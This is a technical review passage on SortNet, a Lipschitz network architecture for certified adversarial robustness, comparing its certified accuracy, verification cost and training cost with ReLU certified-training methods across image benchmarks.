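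This is good evidence that ρ above zero helps under SortNet's training recipe. It is weaker evidence that SortNet is a better architecture, because the recipe leaves out the copying start that *Boosting* used for distance nets. The recipe also trains for 3,000 epochs, which had not helped the plain net under the *Boosting* recipe. When each network uses its own recipe, the median certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.08% for SortNet and 40.06% for the plain net. At 2/255, SortNet still leads by 2.1 points.

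Training time does not explain SortNet's lead at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues also trained SortNet for 1,800 epochs, which takes about as long as training the plain net for 1,300. That version certified 56.05% at 2/255, 1.9 points more than the plain net, and 39.81% at 8/255, slightly less than the plain net.

Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to the additional order statistics, but changing ρ also changes how the network trains. They suggest that the random masks may reduce overfitting. The masks also give occasional updates to weights that would otherwise receive no gradient. With ρ = 0.3 and p = ∞, the second-largest input sets the output on 21% of steps and the third-largest on 6%. The ablation does not include training the same units with an exact sort, which would help separate these effects from the benefit of a richer final network.

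### What remains untried

The practical SortNet uses only a small part of the general design. Every masked layer has the same ρ and every weight is positive, so no unit can learn to subtract one order statistic from another. Zhang and colleagues propose learning ρ separately for each unit but expect its gradient to be complicated, because ρ controls the random sampling. The formula used at test time is easy to differentiate with respect to ρ, but using it in training would require the partial sort that masking avoids. Learning arbitrary weights is even harder, because the masking identity applies only to the geometric series.

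They also leave convolutional designs to future work, although their largest model is partly convolutional. Its first layer applies 60×60 filters at four positions in a 64×64 image, and the next four layers process each position separately with shared weights. The model is close to a fully connected SortNet applied to four overlapping crops, with the head combining the results. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether small local filters would work.

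### SortNet in attack detection

SortNet has since served as a test case for certified detection, where a system may refuse to classify an input but must catch every successful attack up to a stated size. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the fact that an attack that has only just crossed the decision boundary leaves a small margin. Their main detectors estimate a local Lipschitz constant for ordinary pretrained classifiers. They also test the idea on SortNet, whose Lipschitz constant is known.

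The baseline rule flags any input whose SortNet certified radius is below ε, with ε measured in ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, it flags 22.0% of unaltered images at ε = 0.1 and 59.0% at ε = 0.3, compared with 10.5% and 31.5% for the paper's own rule. Both rules flagged every successful attack in the experiment.

The lower false-alarm rates may come from an invalid constant. The ℓ2 rule flags margins below √2·L·ε, where L is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. SortNet guarantees a constant of 1 in ℓ∞, which does not justify setting L = 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can lower one score by ε and raise another by ε, reducing the margin between them by 2ε, so a safe threshold is 2ε.

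A SortNet can, for example, compute the scores x₁ and −x₁, up to a shared constant. Moving x₁ from −0.01 to 0.09 changes the prediction and leaves a margin of 0.18. With ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the detector's threshold would be 0.14, so it would miss this attack. If the experiment used L = 1, its 100% detection rate therefore applies only to the attacks tried and is not guaranteed for others. SortNet's ℓ∞ radius is also valid in ℓ2 and gives the safe threshold of 2ε.

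## Certified accuracies and how they compare in 2026

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.39% of the test images, and no comparison from 2025 or 2026 discussed here lists a higher figure. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the best ReLU networks now certify far more images than SortNet.

### Results for distance nets and SortNet

The table lists clean accuracy, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and certified accuracy, in that order, as percentages from Zhang and colleagues (2022). "New loss" refers to the recipe in *Boosting*. The SortNet figures for TinyImageNet and ImageNet come from the larger, partly convolutional model. Bold marks SortNet's best certified accuracy in each setting.

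| Setting | Original distance net | Original net with head | Distance net, new loss | SortNet | SortNet with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.66 / 97.85 / 97.73 | 98.86 / 97.77 / 97.60 | 98.93 / 98.03 / 97.95 | 99.01 / 98.21 / **98.14** | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 94.62 / 92.64 | 98.56 / 95.05 / 93.09 | 98.56 / 94.73 / 93.20 | 98.46 / 94.64 / **93.40** | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.33 / 51.55 / 50.94 | 65.62 / 51.47 / 51.05 | 60.61 / 54.28 / 54.12 | 65.96 / 57.03 / 56.67 | 67.72 / 57.83 / **56.94** |
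| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.80 / 36.19 / 33.30 | 50.80 / 36.51 / 35.42 | 54.30 / 41.84 / 40.06 | 54.84 / 41.50 / **40.39** | 54.13 / 41.58 / 39.99 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 21.82 / – / 16.31 | 12.57 / 11.09 / 11.04 | – | 25.69 / 21.57 / **18.18** |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | – | – | – | – | 14.79 / 11.93 / **9.54** |

In 2022, SortNet had the highest certified accuracy in its paper's comparison in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where COLT reached 60.5% but was far slower to verify. Zhang and colleagues suggested that designing Lipschitz networks might be a better way to get certified ℓ∞ robustness than devising tighter bounds for ordinary networks.

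On ImageNet, the strongest baseline was CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, at 8.73%. The 9.54% was a record in 2022 but may no longer be the best result. The methods that now lead on TinyImageNet came later, and the 2025 and 2026 comparisons below do not include ImageNet.

The larger SortNet needs almost four times as much computation per image as the smaller one, but it raised median certified accuracy only from 17.46% to 17.64% on TinyImageNet and from 8.93% to 9.41% on ImageNet. These gains are modest evidence for Zhang and colleagues' expectation that still larger models would do better.

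### Newer methods for ReLU networks

Most current certified training still uses IBP, but applies it less strictly. SABR, for example, runs IBP on a small box around an adversarial example instead of on the whole allowed region. MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

(1 − α) · (loss on a PGD example) + α · (IBP loss).

The first term underestimates the worst case and the second overestimates it, so their mixture is not a guaranteed bound. The training loss therefore does not certify robustness, and a complete verifier has to do so after training.

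*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) keeps the IBP term but replaces the first term with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. The method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher on adversarial examples. It then gives a student with the same architecture an adversarial version of each image and trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image.

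Distillation also gives the student a finite target for the gap between class scores. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class and the others grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities p and q, the student's ideal score gap is log(p/q), or about 1.9 when p is 0.7 and q is 0.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother. CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, instead matches the teacher's internal features.

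Comparing these methods is difficult because researchers tune their own methods most carefully. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues trained the main ReLU methods in one code base with systematic tuning, and most of the methods beat their published results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched more widely, using 300 training runs for each method and setting to look for the method's Pareto front, the networks that no other network found beats on both clean and certified accuracy.

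The next table gives clean and certified accuracy. Each "Retuned" row shows one network from the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues, and the CC-DIST and AD-CERT rows follow Melis and colleagues. For SortNet, the table uses the version with the best certified accuracy in each setting.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / **40.39** | 25.69 / 18.18 |
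| IBP, CTBench | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, retuned | 98.52 / **94.00** | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / **30.67** |
| CC-DIST | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
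| AD-CERT | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / **65.08** | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

No method has the highest certified accuracy on every benchmark. SortNet is 4.6 percentage points ahead of AD-CERT at 8/255 in the table published by Melis and colleagues, although they conclude that AD-CERT outperforms all earlier methods on five benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT.

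At 8/255, all the ReLU methods in the table, including plain IBP, have certified accuracies between 35.3% and 35.8%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled. One of their ReLU networks, trained with SABR, reaches 56.06% clean accuracy, slightly above SortNet's, but its certified accuracy of 34.26% is far below SortNet's.

With good tuning, older methods now also beat SortNet in both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Retuned CROWN-IBP reaches 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, and retuned IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet is 3.4 percentage points higher than SortNet's.

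### Why the ranking depends on ε

SortNet trails AD-CERT at small ε because its clean accuracy is lower. At 2/255, it certifies 84% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 82% for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, the figures are 71% and 70%. SortNet's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, 25.69%, is below AD-CERT's certified accuracy, so SortNet would still trail there even if it could certify every correct prediction.

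At ε = 8/255, SortNet and AD-CERT have nearly the same clean accuracy, but SortNet certifies 74% of its correct predictions and AD-CERT 67%. AD-CERT, which uses a ReLU network, has much higher clean accuracy at 2/255, but its accuracy falls by 25.5 points between 2/255 and 8/255, while SortNet's falls by 12.9.

Plain IBP helps explain that advantage. At 2/255, CTBench's IBP network has almost the same clean and certified accuracy as SortNet. Both apply their constraint in full, IBP through bounds over the entire allowed region and SortNet through an architecture that is 1-Lipschitz everywhere. The newer methods raised certified accuracy by about nine points by loosening the IBP constraint. The weight α on the IBP loss is only 0.002 in the MTL-IBP networks with the strongest certificates that Kaulen and colleagues found at 2/255. SortNet's training can vary the emphasis on large margins, but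 it cannot loosen the Lipschitz constraint.

Loosening the constraint works at 2/255 because complete verification can certify many images that incomplete verification cannot. Incomplete verification, which bounds the outputs without splitting the problem into cases, certified 51.35% of images for the original MTL-IBP network. Complete verification raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, complete verification raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%. More ReLUs can switch on or off in a larger region, so the verifier has many more cases to examine and training has to make the bounds tight beforehand.

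This probably explains most of the pattern. ReLU networks need stricter IBP training as ε grows, while SortNet's constraint stays the same. Mao and colleagues likewise find that carefully reducing IBP's regularisation matters most at large ε.

Melis and colleagues mention, but do not test, another possible weakness of 1-Lipschitz architectures: their non-smooth functions and sparse gradients. Sparse gradients may well limit SortNet's accuracy in general, but they do not explain why the ranking reverses, because SortNet's gradients are just as sparse at 8/255, where it leads.

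A large ε is not enough to put SortNet ahead. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SortNet trails retuned IBP by 0.6 points. That ε is 81% of r, the largest perturbation that a perfect classifier could withstand on every training image. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is only 30% of r, so MNIST at 0.3 is the more demanding test by this measure. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that the methods have reached a performance barrier on MNIST, where all of them score close to one another.

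The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate, because TinyImageNet also differs from CIFAR-10 in other ways. SortNet certifies 87% as many images as AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only 64% as many on TinyImageNet. CTBench's IBP network, which has no Lipschitz architecture, drops similarly relative to AD-CERT, from 86% to 70%. Many classes may therefore be difficult for any strictly constrained network.

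### Loose certificates or fragile networks

Accuracy under attack shows how much of SortNet's shortfall comes from weak proofs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the test images divide as follows:

- SortNet misclassifies 45.16% before any attack.
- It classifies 13.34% correctly, but PGD finds an adversarial example.
- For 1.11%, the attack and the proof both fail.
- It certifies the remaining 40.39%.

A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 1.11 points to the certified accuracy. SortNet misclassifies nearly all of the uncertified images, either as they are or under a perturbation, so further progress has to come from a better network. The same is true at 2/255, where a perfect verifier could add at most 0.36 points without a head and 0.89 with one.

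The certificate is looser on the datasets with many classes. On TinyImageNet, PGD defeats 4.12% of the test images, and another 3.39% withstand the attack but are not certified. On ImageNet, the figures are 2.86% and 2.39%. The conventional head is a likely cause, because its bounds come from IBP. The plain distance net on TinyImageNet has a gap of only 0.05 points between PGD and certified accuracy, though it is also much less accurate. A tighter verifier for the head could raise SortNet's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet to at most 21.57%, still well below the leading ReLU networks.

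The next table compares these results with ReLU networks. Each cell gives accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. The two adversarially trained networks use CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional architecture that the certified ReLU networks also use. EDAC is a variant of adversarial training designed to generalise better to new images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
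|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 57.83 / 56.94 | 41.50 / 40.39 | 21.57 / 18.18 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 67.69 / 64.41 | 36.02 / 35.41 | 28.49 / 27.73 |
| AD-CERT | 68.39 / 65.08 | 36.69 / 35.84 | 31.14 / 28.19 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 72.41 / about 0 | 35.93 / about 0 | 33.16 / about 0 |
| Adversarial training, EDAC | 72.42 / about 0 | 42.48 / about 0 | 33.16 / about 0 |

The attacks differ between rows. Zhang and colleagues used PGD on SortNet, Mao and colleagues combined PGD with a branch-and-bound attack on MTL-IBP, and the other rows use AutoAttack. A stronger attack might lower SortNet's figures slightly, but never below its certified accuracy.

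At 8/255, SortNet is therefore actually more robust than both certified ReLU networks in the table. Its certified accuracy of 40.39% exceeds their accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not certify either of them at that level. SortNet is also more robust than the PGD-trained CNN7, whose robust accuracy is at most 35.93%.

EDAC is about as robust as SortNet at this ε. SortNet's true robust accuracy is between 40.39% and 41.50%, and EDAC's is at most 42.48%. But the EDAC network classifies 78.95% of unaltered images correctly, 24 points more than SortNet, so choosing SortNet means giving up that ordinary accuracy in exchange for proofs of robustness. CNN7 is small by the standards of adversarial training, so 42.48% is not the best empirical robustness available.

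The EDAC result also shows that architecture does not limit certified ReLU networks to about 36% at 8/255. A CNN7 can withstand attacks on more images than that, but training it so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy. AD-CERT's teacher has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, while the student, with the same architecture, has 53.69% and 36.69%.

At 2/255, SortNet is much less robust than the adversarially trained networks, with accuracy under attack almost 15 points lower. The looseness of its certificate lowers its certified accuracy by less than one point.

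### The cost of certification

SortNet certifies the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 8 seconds on an RTX 3090. Kaulen and colleagues used a much faster card, an H100, and needed an average of 47 seconds per image for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, or about 131 hours per network. The average falls to 12 seconds at 8/255, where faster methods decide most images before the verifier needs to split cases.

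Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10 hardly changed the comparison between methods. The shorter limit reduced the verification time for an MTL-IBP network at 2/255 to about 21 hours, which is still more than 9,000 times as long as SortNet takes. They argue that research should aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

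The ranking at 2/255 would probably change under incomplete verification. The published MTL-IBP network then certifies 51.35% and the published CROWN-IBP network 53.97%, both less than SortNet's 56.94%. This comparison somewhat favours SortNet, because the MTL-IBP settings were tuned for complete verification. The retuned CROWN-IBP network might also do better than the published one.

A researcher who certifies a test set once can wait a week for verification, but a system that needs a certificate for each new image before acting on it could rarely wait 47 seconds per image. Such a system could use SortNet.

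### The cost of training

Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe SortNet's certified training as "free" because an epoch takes about as long as for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, SortNet needs 14.0 seconds per epoch, compared with 70.4 for a later version of IBP and 252 for COLT. The differences are larger on ImageNet:

| Method | Seconds per epoch, TinyImageNet | Seconds per epoch, ImageNet 64×64 |
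|---|---|---|
| SortNet with head | 39 | 715 |
| Larger SortNet with head | 156 | 2,192 |
| IBP | 735 | 11,026 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 1,256 | 16,269 |

The smaller SortNet trains about 22 times as fast per epoch as CROWN-IBP on ImageNet and certifies slightly more images. The speed comparisons may overstate SortNet's advantage, because Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the baselines' batch sizes to fit them into 24 GB of memory, which can slow training. The larger SortNet took four days to train on two graphics cards.

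SortNet trains for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, which takes 11.7 hours. Current ReLU methods use far fewer epochs. Kaulen and colleagues trained their networks for 160 epochs at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255. Their search trained 300 MTL-IBP networks at 8/255 in 340 hours, including quick checks of certified accuracy, or a little over an hour per network. Their faster card accounts for part of the difference, but SortNet has no clear advantage in total training time.

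At 8/255, training one network and certifying it on a whole test set takes less time with SortNet than with MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP needs about one hour of training and 33 hours of verification, while SortNet needs 11.7 hours of training and 8 seconds of verification.

### Tuning on test images

Many papers on certified training choose their settings by accuracy on the test set, so their reported results are partly due to luck. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments so that others could compare results, then measured the effect. They repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse than the corresponding one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all were worse. Having fewer images to tune on may have contributed, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated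 performance.

SortNet's results may have the same bias. Zhang and colleagues write that they chose ρ, the parameter that controls the weights on sorted inputs, by cross-validation. But they list only training and test sets, and do not say which images they used to compare values of ρ. The chosen value also varies between 0.15 and 0.4 across CIFAR-10 settings.

A method can also score lower because it was tuned less. Zhang and colleagues did not tune ρ on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The search by Kaulen and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from the 17.87% in the literature to 21.60%, and nobody has run a similar search for SortNet. SortNet might also gain several points from one, but it would need about 12 to reach the best ReLU result.

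The code and the teacher network can affect certified accuracy more than the method does. Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST in their own setup and got 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with the 64.60% its author had reported. They attribute the difference mainly to the teacher.

### Best runs and medians

An appendix to the SortNet paper describes the paper's results as medians of eight runs, but the main tables report the run with the highest certified accuracy. *Boosting* reports medians, so comparing its figures with those in SortNet's main tables favours SortNet.

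| Setting | SortNet's best run | SortNet's median | Distance net with new loss, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.07% | 97.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.38% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 56.47% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 40.08% | 40.06% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 17.64% | – |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 9.54% | 9.41% | – |

On TinyImageNet, the larger SortNet's lead over IBP, claimed in 2022, came from picking the best run. The model's median of 17.64% equals the best IBP result in the paper's comparison.

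Several small leads among ReLU methods are equally uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues trained each selected configuration with three random seeds and found standard deviations as high as 0.5 points. AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by only 0.32 points at 8/255 and 0.48 at 2/255, too little to rank them with confidence.

SortNet's lead at 8/255 is much too large for this to explain. The worst of its eight runs reaches 39.29% certified accuracy, 3.4 points more than the best ReLU result in any of these comparisons, even though the ReLU methods had far more tuning.

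### Fully connected and convolutional networks

SortNet and CNN7 differ in connectivity and size as well as in their neurons. SortNet's CIFAR-10 models are fully connected and have about 121 million parameters. CNN7 is convolutional and has about 17 million, most of them in one fully connected layer. A CNN7 with no robustness training reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

SortNet's low clean accuracy at small ε might therefore come from the lack of convolution as much as from the Lipschitz constraint. The results above cannot separate these causes. A convincing test would compare a well-tuned convolutional SortNet with a fully connected one at ε = 2/255.
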